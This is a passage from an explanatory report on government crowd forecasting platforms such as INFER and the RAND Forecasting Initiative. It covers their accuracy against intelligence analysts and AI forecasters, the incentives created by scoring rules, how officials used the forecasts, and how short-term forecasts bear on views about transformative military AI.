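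Most of the later argument is about a study by Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with prices on the analysts' classified prediction market, using 139 questions from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market. In this field, such percentages generally measure how much lower the Brier score is, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* concludes from the project's tables.

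Arb, a small research consultancy, reviewed this and similar studies in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) and concluded that people had misread the result. Arb noted that the analysts traded on a market with few active participants, while the volunteers answered a poll. The project combined the volunteers' latest forecasts using a version of its weighted formula that also took account of people's expertise and psychological profiles. Goldstein's team chose this formula after the results were in because it was the project's most accurate, although they replied that several others came within 2 percent of it.

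The volunteers and analysts did about equally well when both groups used a market, but the volunteers did notably worse than the analysts when the project simply averaged the volunteers' forecasts. Arb's reviewers therefore credited part of the 34.7 percent to the formula.

The reviewers also made a mistake in their first version, which described the winners as superforecasters. A reader objected that the formula had pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, and the reviewers corrected the text. Good Judgment confirmed a few days later that the study had included no group made up only of superforecasters. Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, later wrote that no data exist for a direct comparison between superforecasters and the analysts' market. The nearest evidence is indirect. A year after Goldstein's comparison,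 superforecasters trading on their own market did about as well as the same formula on the same questions. The two executives also doubted that Ignatius had taken his figure from Goldstein's data, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on a question about the price of the ruble.

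Even on the cautious reading, volunteers without secret information matched analysts who had it, which is remarkable. But the result is little evidence that the forecasts on INFER and RAND were accurate, because both sites reported the mean of all forecasts, and that method was less accurate than the analysts. An official who trusted the sites' crowd forecasts because of the 30 percent claim was relying on results from a different formula, which the sites said they planned to adopt later.

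### Written intelligence reports

Analysts spend most of their time writing reports, so a market may be a poor test of their work. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the classified market with 41 reports by teams of leading specialists. They posted 99 predictions from the reports as questions on the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability implied for each prediction. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the outcome than the reports' were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both sides had access to secret information, so the study tests a way of combining judgments rather than the value of that information.

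The readers had also recorded their own forecasts before and after reading, and those undermine the result. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, reanalyzed the data using Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' first estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
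| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers were as accurate as the market. After reading the reports they were slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Mandel suspected that their estimates of what the reports implied partly reflected their own opinions. The accuracy of readers' own forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the accuracy of their estimates for the reports. Because there were only five readers, a better or worse group could have made the reports look more or less accurate.

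The simplest remedy is Mandel's proposal to give analysts and the market the same questions and ask some of the analysts for numbers from the start. Until an agency does this, it will remain unclear whether the market in the study beat the reports because it combined many opinions or because its participants had to state a number.

### Experts without secrets

Studies comparing skilled forecasters with subject experts mostly show little difference between them. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In the only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which was unpublished, the forecasters did about 3 percent better.

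In a later and larger test, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022 to discuss threats to humanity, including AI and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and experts equally accurate overall. Experts narrowly beat the crowd in RAND's lithography comparison, but only one of its two questions had a known outcome.

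Matching the experts is still a useful result for crowd forecasting, because practiced amateurs are easier to recruit than specialists and will answer questions on many subjects. Machine learning might be an exception. Technicalities and colleagues suggested, with only 40 percent confidence, that predicting what larger AI models will be able to do takes technical understanding, and that organizers should recruit competent researchers who also like forecasting. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected to pitting forecasters against experts and wanted them to work together as much as possible.

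### Metaculus on AI

Metaculus has asked many more questions about AI than Foretell did. After critics described its performance on yes-or-no questions about AI as "near chance", Metaculus analyzed all its AI forecasts. It reported a Brier score of 0.207, on the scale from 0 to 1, and argued that this was not the same as flipping a coin. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, so Metaculus's score was about 17 percent better.

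A coin flip is not the hardest baseline to beat, because most of the events that platforms ask about do not happen. About 30 percent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes. Someone who knew only this and always answered 30 percent would score

(0.3 × 0.7²) + (0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.21.

If AI questions followed the same pattern, the crowd barely beat this baseline. But AI questions may have resolved as yes more often, which would make the baseline easier to beat, and Metaculus found that its forecasts clearly beat naive methods. It also found that forecasters did better on questions about dates and quantities than on yes-or-no questions.

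Such records take a long time to build. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus forecasts on AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly (Open Philanthropy, 2023), and AI systems were very different from those of 2019. More recent tests of Metaculus's crowd cover all its subjects together, and most use the crowd as a benchmark for AI forecasters.

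### What relative scores reward

INFER and RAND ranked people by relative Brier score, so the way it works affects who appeared to be good and perhaps how people forecast. In its simplest form the calculation is

relative Brier score = forecaster's Brier score − crowd's Brier score.

A negative relative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the crowd. If the crowd scores 0.30 on a hard question and a forecaster scores 0.25, her relative score is −0.05. Because the crowd's score is subtracted from hers, attempting hard questions doesn't in itself lower her ranking.

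Relative scores don't remove luck, however. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov 2023) defines forecasting skill as strong relative performance that stays consistent over many questions, and many people on the leaderboards had answered very few. In the fall of 2024, 13 of the top 17 people on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard had forecast on only one or two questions. The scores appear to be totals, since the leader's −0.93 over 21 questions would be impossibly good as an average. The person in third place had gained 0.76 on a single question, which can happen only if the rest of the crowd was badly wrong, and one such success may be luck.

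*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that giving an honest forecast on every question is not always the best way to climb a leaderboard. Nuño Sempere, who led Foretell's leaderboard in November 2020, wrote it with a fellow forecaster. If a site ranks people by their average relative score, a good forecaster does better to avoid questions on which the crowd is already confident and right. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5 percent chance and she knows it won't happen. Her forecast of 0 percent improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.005, a relative score of −0.005. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to average −0.05 or better, so a perfect answer would make her average worse.

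Foretell avoided this by adding up relative scores instead of averaging them, but a total rewards people for answering as many questions as possible, even if they only copy the crowd. Copying works whenever the site compares a forecaster with the average score of the others. If two people forecast 20 and 60 percent, a third who copies their average of 40 percent will beat their average score by 0.08 whether or not the event happens. Copying does little harm to the crowd forecast at first, but people who don't think about a question rarely return to it, and their old forecasts dilute the new information that others bring.

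Relative scores also give forecasters a reason to keep information to themselves, since a useful comment helps their rivals. Nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on no more than 21 percent of the questions they answered, and one top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less after realizing that sharing information was not in their interest. When a Metaculus tournament on AI progress offered $50,000 in prizes, the organizers had to require at least three comments from each participant. Foretell and its successors collected rationales for most forecasts, but a forecaster can write a comment or rationale without revealing her best evidence.

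Prizes can discourage honest forecasts. If only the winner is paid, a forecaster may do best by betting on a surprise, because everyone else will predict the expected result too. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulation of a contest with five questions and 30 rivals, a perfect forecaster had a 13.5 percent chance of finishing in the top three if she was honest and 17.3 percent if she distorted two forecasts. The advantage of distorting a single forecast was much smaller once a contest had about ten questions.

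The most serious flaw they found concerns timing, and it affected Good Judgment Open, Foretell and other sites on the same software. These sites average a forecaster's daily scores, but a question closes early if the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question that is due to stay open for a year. The event has a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of the first two weeks, and if it doesn't happen then, it never will. A forecaster gives a probability *p* for the first two weeks and 0 percent for the rest of the year. If the event happens, those two weeks are her whole score. If it does not, they are only two weeks out of 52, and the other 50 are perfect. Counting only the yes side, her expected score is

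0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2 ÷ 52) × *p*².

If the forecaster gives her honest forecast of 10 percent, her expected score is 0.081, where lower is better. Forecasting 74 percent gives 0.026, the best score she can expect. Exaggerating does little harm to her score if the event doesn't happen, because nearly a year of easy perfect scores will offset the mistake. The site could remove the incentive to exaggerate by dividing by the planned 52 weeks whether or not the event happens.

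Many security questions are about whether something, such as an Entity List addition, an attack or a deal, will happen by a certain date, so the flaw would tend to push early forecasts too high. Sempere and Lawsen noticed this pattern in a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, although they did not believe people were exaggerating on purpose. Forecasters can learn from their results that high early forecasts score better, without working out why.

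Some forecasters think openly about points. A member of Foretell's top 1 percent wrote that a yes on an antitrust question would earn him a lot of points, whereas a no could come only years later, when he would probably no longer care about his score. RAND's rules let people quit a question and receive no score for the days after they left. This was fair to volunteers who had run out of time, but it also let someone with an early lead keep it without risking a later mistake.

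The timing flaw also complicates the comparison with intelligence analysts. Technicalities and colleagues note that the Good Judgment Project rewarded its poll forecasters under a rule with this flaw, that the markets used a different rule, and that Goldstein's team then judged everyone by the flawed one. Sempere and Lawsen thought such effects might have given the project an undeserved lead of 10 to 20 percent over competing teams. Since its superforecasters were 35 to 72 percent more accurate than those teams, it would still have won the tournament.

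### AI forecasters in 2026

By 2026, AI systems could provide a second opinion on a forecast in minutes, and they had improved quickly. In 2024, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a system that searched for relevant news, made several forecasts and combined them. Its accuracy came close to that of human crowds on competitive forecasting sites. A year later, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had lower (better) Brier scores than the human crowd but were significantly less accurate than a group of expert forecasters.

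AI models quickly overtook ordinary people on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters. The median member of the public ranked second in the fall of 2024, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of recent tests. Half of a model's score comes from questions taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The other half comes from questions that a program writes from databases of economic, conflict and other statistics.

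A forecasting site's crowd differs from the public in that ranking because its members chose to take part and often have years of practice. On Metaculus's continuous ranking, AI systems were close to the crowd forecast in accuracy but still behind the site's Pro Forecasters.

The gap between AI systems and the best people seemed stubborn in 2024 and 2025. Every quarter, Metaculus matched a team of the best bots against a team of its Pros, with a score of 0 meaning equal accuracy and a negative score meaning that the bots did worse:

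| Quarter | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the bots may not have fallen further behind, but there is no sign that they caught up. In the second of these quarters, the Pros' median forecast was more accurate than any of the 32 bots that had answered enough questions to compare. Metaculus found that the best bot's probabilities were about as reliable as the Pros' on average. When either gave an event a 70 percent chance, it happened about 70 percent of the time. But the Pros were better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't.

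More recent figures suggest that AI systems have considerable forecasting skill, though they include no human forecasters for comparison. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write, forecast and resolve 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, on the scale from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 0.149. Since 29 percent of the questions resolved as yes, a forecaster who always answered 29 percent would have scored about 0.21. The set included 168 questions on international security and diplomacy, so it is closer to the subjects of INFER and RAND than many tests of AI are.

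Bosse and colleagues also tried breaking a question into smaller ones before answering it, as CSET and RAND had done with people. On one set of questions, this improved the AI system's score from 0.141 to 0.132. The researchers could measure the benefit because the larger questions had answers, whereas nobody could score the larger question that CSET's smaller ones informed.

AI systems may change how platforms are run even more than how forecasts are made. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of their automatically written questions had to be voided, compared with a historical rate of about 8 percent on Metaculus. A human expert who checked 100 of the automatic resolutions found four errors. In two, the system gave the wrong answer. In the other two, it should have voided the question because the source lacked the required data, which is also how Foretell lost its spending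 questions.

Human crowds now forecast partly with the help of AI. RAND already allowed its forecasters to use AI tools for research in 2024, so the AI systems competing with its crowd may have contributed to any strong forecasts the crowd made in its last seasons. The AI models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Companies have since released much stronger ones, so the best human forecasters' lead may well have narrowed.

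## How governments used the forecasts

Suppose a crowd raises its estimate of the chance that China will restrict exports of a certain mineral from 10 to 40 percent. An official who had not been following the subject may now look into it, in which case the forecast has served as a warning. If she stockpiles more of the mineral because of the forecast, it has also informed a decision. A year later, she can compare the crowd's estimate and her own expectation with what China did, and learn from the comparison even if she ignored the forecast at the time.

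There is little public evidence of any of these uses. INFER and RAND published examples of forecasts that came true, but neither named a decision that an official made differently because of one. Almost all the information about their work with government offices comes from their own announcements. Independent evidence from interviews suggests that the intelligence agencies made very little use of their classified market.

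### From an official's problem to a report

In 2023 INFER began holding workshops with experts from inside and outside the intelligence and defense agencies to break officials' broad concerns down into questions. The workshops dealt with Iran's nuclear capabilities and its influence over armed groups in the region. INFER did similar work on disruptions to chip supply chains. *How INFER enhances the connection between hard science and policy* (Tolchard, 2023) describes how INFER divided competitiveness in AI into academic research, skilled people and technological innovation.

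Officials then received periodic "snapshot reports" of the crowd forecasts. During 2023 INFER added language-model summaries of the forecasters' reasons and a heat map of how each forecast affected the larger issue. Users could also ask for an alert when a crowd forecast changed sharply, but only for questions they had forecast themselves. Officials who read the reports but didn't forecast presumably had to wait for the next report to learn of such a change.

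INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department among its users but did not name particular offices. *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*, an article in the University of Maryland's news site Maryland Today, said the forecasts went to different recipients depending on their interests. Adam Siegel, the chief executive of Cultivate Labs, told the site that every question was a high priority for someone.

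RAND's own researchers were often the first to read its forecasts. In 2024 the forecasting team worked with colleagues who studied China's lithography machines, security in Africa, and Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 elections. The team also collected forecasts for an unnamed US government client on economic crises in South America and Africa, Chinese AI, the war in Syria, and the risk of hostile action in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. RAND hired six of its pro forecasters to coach its analysts and help them use forecasts in their research.

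The plan for classified sites seems not to have been carried out. The sites were still only a goal when RAND took over in 2024, and no public source reports that one opened. Agencies could have opened one without announcing it, although researchers were able to write about the earlier classified market. Without such a site, forecasters could not use classified information. Officials also had to avoid questions that would reveal their plans, which probably ruled out some they most wanted to ask.

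### Warnings

INFER's most relevant example of a warning is about chip export controls. Tolchard reports that from 30 January 2023, the crowd gave Japan a more than 90 percent chance of joining the American restrictions on China by 31 March. Japan announced its controls on 31 March.

A company that sold Japanese equipment to Chinese chipmakers could have benefited from two months' notice. American officials needed it much less, because their government had been negotiating with Japan. News organizations had also reported an agreement on 27 January, three days before the date Tolchard gives. The crowd still deserves credit for forecasting the timing, since Japan could easily have taken longer to turn an agreement into rules.

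Tolchard's other example is an 89 percent forecast that the Brothers of Italy would win the most seats in Italy's 2022 election. The party had led the polls, and it did win the most seats. Tolchard doesn't say how many equally confident forecasts failed. If a crowd's 90 percent forecasts are reliable, about one in ten should fail, so a list of successes can't show whether officials should trust the next warning.

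In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim, a pro forecaster who worked at RAND until December 2025, recalls being in a group that predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He gives no date or probability for the prediction, and the US government was warning of an invasion in the weeks beforehand. Heim's own research is closer to military AI. He and his colleagues estimated that the computing power used for AI was growing exponentially, and he thinks the time to alert policymakers is when a trend is exponential. He also says that his forecasting work showed him the growing importance of computing power before it was reflected in Nvidia's share price. But the growth estimate came from research on past trends rather than a crowd forecast, and Heim names no policy that it changed.

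Even less is public about warnings from Cosmic Bazaar. The Economist reported that the platform's users forecast whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. When the British and American programs announced their joint questions in 2023, Russell said in INFER's announcement that both programs had already had a positive effect on policy, but he gave no example.

### Decisions

The best figure for actual use is one person's estimate. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the classified market or the ACE program, and one of them thought finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in its ten years. That is one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts on the market. A citation also doesn't show that a reader changed a decision. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to cite the ACE polls in a finished report,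 although the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course among analysts.

One government office, the State Department's Bureau of International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs, is on record as a user of forecasting tournaments. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) published a case study of how the bureau used them. INFER and RAND published nothing similar about an office they had served.

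Russell promised in 2022 that INFER's forecasts would directly support policy guidance and decisions about resources. At the end of 2024, RAND still described most such uses as plans. The Africa researchers intended to use the forecasts in future commentaries, and the lithography forecasts were going to inform proposals on American AI policy. RAND published its lithography comparison in May 2026, about 18 months after the crowd had finished forecasting and four months after the first question's deadline, though the researchers may have briefed officials earlier.

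Supporters of forecasting say that its important uses are confidential. The essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* started a debate about the value of forecasting in 2026. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argued that they could not point to a decision it had demonstrably improved. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute had advised senior US national security officials and influenced AI companies' safety policies, but could not share most of the details. A representative of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy.

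Both replies came from people whose organizations depend on demand for forecasting, and outsiders can't check them. But the lack of public examples is only moderate evidence that officials ignored the forecasts, because secrecy is normal in national security. It is stronger evidence that they ignored forecasts from INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, because those programs' questions and forecasts were public and both had strong reason to publicize a success.

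### Records to learn from

The platforms did leave records, and an analyst can use the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive to check when the crowd noticed a change. In the lithography comparison, for example, RAND used such a record to study its own methods.

Cosmic Bazaar ranked its users purely by accuracy, so the British government could find out which of its officials forecast well, if they answered enough questions. Users made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year, about eight per person, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. The government has not published what it learned.

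INFER and RAND published scores for their forecasters but no reviews of how the forecasts influenced officials' decisions and how those decisions turned out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for the administration that took office in January 2025, recommends such reviews. Officials would have to write down what they intended to do before they saw a forecast, since otherwise they could hardly tell afterwards whether it had changed their minds.

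One participant in the 2026 debate had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. He said almost everyone he spoke to saw good forecasts as a side effect and mainly valued the work of producing them, such as writing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. If they are right, INFER's workshops may have helped officials even when nobody used the resulting probabilities, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

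### Why analysts rarely used the market

Samotin and colleagues asked their interviewees how a new forecasting program could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacles they implied. One answer could count under several obstacles.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional incentive, or no office was responsible | 15 | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 14 | 56% |
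| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 12 | 48% |
| The platform was hard to use | 2 | 8% |
| People did not understand or trust the method | 2 | 8% |

The order of the top three means little, because one or two interviewees could have changed it. The question may also have favored the first obstacle, since people asked how to make a program permanent are likely to think of offices and budgets. Because the researchers found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, the group was probably more favorable to the method than most analysts are.

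One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Another said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither the market nor ACE summarized systematically.

The first objection is true of some decisions and false of others. Suppose that preparing for an event costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million in damage if the event happened. Preparing is worthwhile if

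probability × $40 million > $10 million,

which means any probability above 25 percent. The difference between 20 and 40 percent then decides the matter. If preparing cost only $2 million, it would be worthwhile at either figure, and a more precise forecast would add nothing. An official therefore has to know roughly where her own threshold lies before a probability can help her.

INFER's summaries of forecasters' reasons partly answered the second objection. RAND and Metaculus went further in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, where they accept that narrow forecasts are not very useful in isolation. In their method, a team writes scenarios and identifies the forces behind them and their early signs. Forecasters estimate the probability of each sign, and the team adds these probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to the scenarios. If a question's outcome contradicts an assumption, the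 team reconsiders the scenario. Officials get an account of where events may be heading, supported by the probabilities. As with Foretell's scenarios, the team still has to judge how much each sign reveals about the larger outcome.

Forecasting questions can fail to address the decisions officials face. One interviewee complained that forecasting enthusiasts cared too much about "asking things that can be measured". The Federation of American Scientists traces this emphasis to IARPA's tournaments, which were meant to find out how accurate crowds could be. They needed many questions that were easy to write and resolve, and they sacrificed relevance to get them. The federation proposes that officials help write the questions and have a simple way to request forecasts, with a faster procedure for crises. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* recommends choosing questions by how much their answers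 could improve a decision, and scheduling briefings to fit the government's planning cycle.

These remedies are sensible, but INFER has already tried the first. It had policymakers define its questions starting in 2022, and that alone produced no publicly documented decision. Timing may matter more, since even a well-chosen question doesn't help an official who gets the answer after the meeting.

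Distrust of the crowd led several interviewees to ask how many people had taken part, who they were and what they knew about the subject. Others asked how the method worked or how accurate the forecasters had been in the past. A platform whose users go by pseudonyms can meet these reasonable requests only in part, by publishing users' scores and describing their backgrounds as a group.

Yet anonymity was probably not the main problem, because the participants in the classified market were government colleagues and a former analyst still said he had seen them as bored people "who did not have an actual job." Of the 18 interviewees who gave an opinion on where to put a future platform, nine wanted it to be unclassified, three wanted it to be classified and six wanted one of each. All the interviewees favored inviting allies. Supporters of an unclassified platform expected it to attract more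 people and more varied views, while one supporter of a classified platform worried about leaks.

No agency took permanent responsibility for the classified market. One interviewee said of the general problem that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The National Intelligence Council, which produces the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside the agency's research mission.

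Individual analysts also had reasons to stay away. A market gives junior and senior analysts' opinions the same standing, and it leaves a record of mistakes. Even analysts who were willing to use the market's forecasts found them hard to cite in the format that finished reports require.

Many interviewees thought a powerful supporter could solve most of this. Analysts would have a reason to include crowd forecasts if a senior official asked to see them or if they appeared in the President's Daily Brief. Ten interviewees wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to run a future platform, and eight preferred the National Intelligence Council. Sixty percent would require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality. Limiting it to large disagreements might avoid some of that,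 because analysts would not have to write about forecasts close to their own.

### Forecasting as a supplement

In the RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (May 2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro argue that intelligence analysts should add forecasting to the methods they already use. Those methods include structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for testing one's reasoning. In red team analysis, for example, analysts look at a problem from an opponent's side. They argue that forecasting can strengthen such techniques by adding probabilities, clearer statements of uncertainty and well-defined questions. They present forecasting as a support for established methods, not a replacement.

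Samotin and colleagues explain that Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires analysts to use structured techniques, consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty clearly. A manager could therefore introduce forecasting as a better way to meet existing standards, which would give experts less reason to see it as a threat to their status. There is also some evidence that forecasting and intelligence analysis complement each other, since the readers in Mandel's reanalysis forecast better after reading the intelligence reports.

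But analysts can easily leave out forecasts that are offered as a supplement. The classified market was available alongside ordinary analysis for a decade, and analysts hardly ever cited it. Calling forecasting a supplement may reduce opposition, but it gives busy analysts no reason to use it and makes no one responsible for it.

### The end of the RAND program

RAND has not publicly said when or why the RAND Forecasting Initiative ended. The program closed between May 2025, when RAND was still describing its ambitions for it, and August 2026. Papers RAND published in May 2026 show that its forecasting research continued until then, but they don't show whether the platform was still taking forecasts.

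The grantmaker that funded INFER's start, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the field's main funders. During the same period, it closed its Forecasting Fund, which had granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to participants in the 2026 debate. It may still support forecasting through its other funds. The participants did not connect the closure with RAND's decision, which could equally have resulted from a change in RAND's priorities or its government clients' budgets.

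The closure of RAND's program is poor evidence that the forecasts were inaccurate or useless. The program may have ended for lack of an owner, as the classified market did, or for a different reason.

Officials have lost a public crowd with years of practice on security questions. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested the RAND program and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, as possible operators of a new intelligence community platform. MITRE would have to recruit forecasters or find them elsewhere.

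### What remains

No US government crowd forecasting platform is publicly known to be operating. In June 2022, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reported that the National Intelligence Council would pilot one again. Perry World House (2022), a global policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended a classified and an unclassified version, run as a poll by an office central to the intelligence agencies. There is no public account of what became of the pilot.

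In 2023, Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who oversees standards for government analysts, was running the forecasting platform Cosmic Bazaar. The platform's current status is unclear.

Governments can still get forecasts from outside organizations. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is in contact with the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's science and technology department. Its head expects AI forecasters to become useful to officials partly because officials could give them confidential documents. AI forecasters could then do some of the work planned for INFER's classified sites without a large crowd with security clearances. An agency would still have to decide who was responsible for using the results.

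## From short-term answers to views on transformative military AI

None of Foretell's questions about contracts, chipmakers or drones asked whether AI would change the balance of military power between major states. AI that did so would be transformative, while AI that made existing forces somewhat better would not. An official may still hope to learn something about the larger question from the crowd's short-term answers. Her argument would run like this:

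1. Some events in the next few months or years are more likely if transformative military AI is coming than if it is not.
2. Crowds forecast those events well.
3. So when a crowd forecast for one of those events changes, her estimate of the chance of transformative military AI should change too.

The argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how far her estimate should move. That depends mostly on how much more likely the events are in one case than in the other.

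### A worked example

Suppose the official starts with a 20 percent chance that transformative military AI will arrive by 2040. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) She first considers a weak indicator, such as a large rise in the Pentagon's AI budget. She gives it a 70 percent chance if transformative military AI is coming and a 50 percent chance if it is not. If the budget does rise, her new estimate is

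(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.14 ÷ 0.54 = 26 percent.

If it does not rise, her estimate falls to 13 percent.

A strong indicator would be something hard to explain in any other way. A major power might replace most of its crewed combat aircraft with autonomous ones, for example. She gives this a 40 percent chance if transformative military AI is coming and only 5 percent if it is not. If it happens, her estimate becomes

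(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.08 ÷ 0.12 = 67 percent.

If it does not happen, her estimate falls to 14 percent. The strong indicator is less likely than the weak one whether or not transformative military AI is on the way, but it would raise her estimate much more if it occurred, because it would be eight times as likely with such AI on the way as without it.

A crowd gives her a probability and not an outcome, so she has to average the two possible results. Her own numbers imply a 12 percent chance of the strong indicator. If the crowd also says 12 percent, she has learned nothing and stays at 20. If the crowd then raises its forecast to 30 percent, her estimate becomes

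(0.30 × 0.67) + (0.70 × 0.14) = 30 percent.

An equal rise of 18 points for the weak indicator, from 54 to 72 percent, would take her only from 20 to 22.

This calculation assumes that the crowd changed its forecast for reasons related to transformative military AI. That may not be true, so she needs to know why the forecast changed as well as by how much. Suppose Congress orders the air force to retire its old aircraft and buy cheap drones, regardless of what the drones can do. The chance of the event without transformative military AI might then rise from 5 to 27.5 percent. The crowd forecast would again be 30 percent, but her estimate should stay at 20 percent and would rise only to 27 percent if the event happened.

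### Three Foretell questions

The same arithmetic works for real questions, but someone has to estimate the two conditional probabilities. Those in this table are also invented, and readers can substitute their own. The official again starts at 20 percent.

| Event | Chance if transformative military AI is coming | Chance if not | Her estimate if it happens | Her estimate if it does not | Crowd forecast | Her estimate after the forecast |
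|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI research contracts exceed $500 million in the second half of 2020 | 55% | 50% | 22% | 18% | 33% | 19% |
| SMIC joins the Entity List by 14 October 2020 | 25% | 20% | 24% | 19% | 18% | 20% |
| US military acknowledges a lethal autonomous drone attack within a year | 20% | 12% | 29% | 19% | 17% | 20% |

The two chances for spending are close together because the Pentagon would have been buying AI research in 2020 whether or not the research would change warfare. Six months is also a short time for a budget that officials plan years ahead. A listing of SMIC could mean that U.S. officials thought AI would decide future wars, but it could equally be part of a trade dispute.

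The drone question was closest to the subject, but a drone that selects and kills one person without an operator is not necessarily a better weapon than a piloted one. Such drones might matter more if the military could build a hundred thousand of them. Foretell did not ask how many there would be or how well they would perform.

None of the three forecasts changes the official's estimate by as much as one point. When the drone forecast later rose from 17 to 24 percent, her estimate would have risen by less than a point. Even if she treated the drone attack as a strong indicator, with chances of 40 and 5 percent, a forecast of 17 percent would raise her estimate only to 23 percent.

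Perfect forecasts would not have helped much either. The contracts came in below $500 million and the government did not list SMIC by the deadline, and knowing both answers would lower her estimate from 20 to about 17 percent. The questions were measurable and the crowd did fairly well on them, but the first premise was weak because their answers had little to do with transformative military AI.

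### Combining several questions

Tetlock's answer to this problem was to ask many questions at once. Page and colleagues quote his hope that clusters of short-term questions could "collectively tip the scales of plausibility in high-stakes debates." An event that has a 70 percent chance of happening if a view is right, and a 50 percent chance if it is wrong, raises the official's confidence in that view from 20 to 26 percent when it happens. If the events are independent, three of them raise it to 41 percent and ten raise it to 88 percent.

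That is right only if the events are independent of one another once she has assumed that transformative military AI is or isn't coming, and military AI indicators seldom are. A single large defense budget could raise AI contracts, research grants, job postings and drone purchases in the same year, and an official who counted all four separately would count the same evidence four times. If one budget decision explained all ten events in the example, her probability should be closer to 26 percent than to 88.

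*Issue Decomposition*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's guide to breaking down policy questions, presents such clusters as a way to combine forecasting with scenario planning, since forecasts become less accurate over longer time horizons.

### The search for informative questions

A few years later, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how informative a question is before anyone knows its answer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. The study's main question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100.

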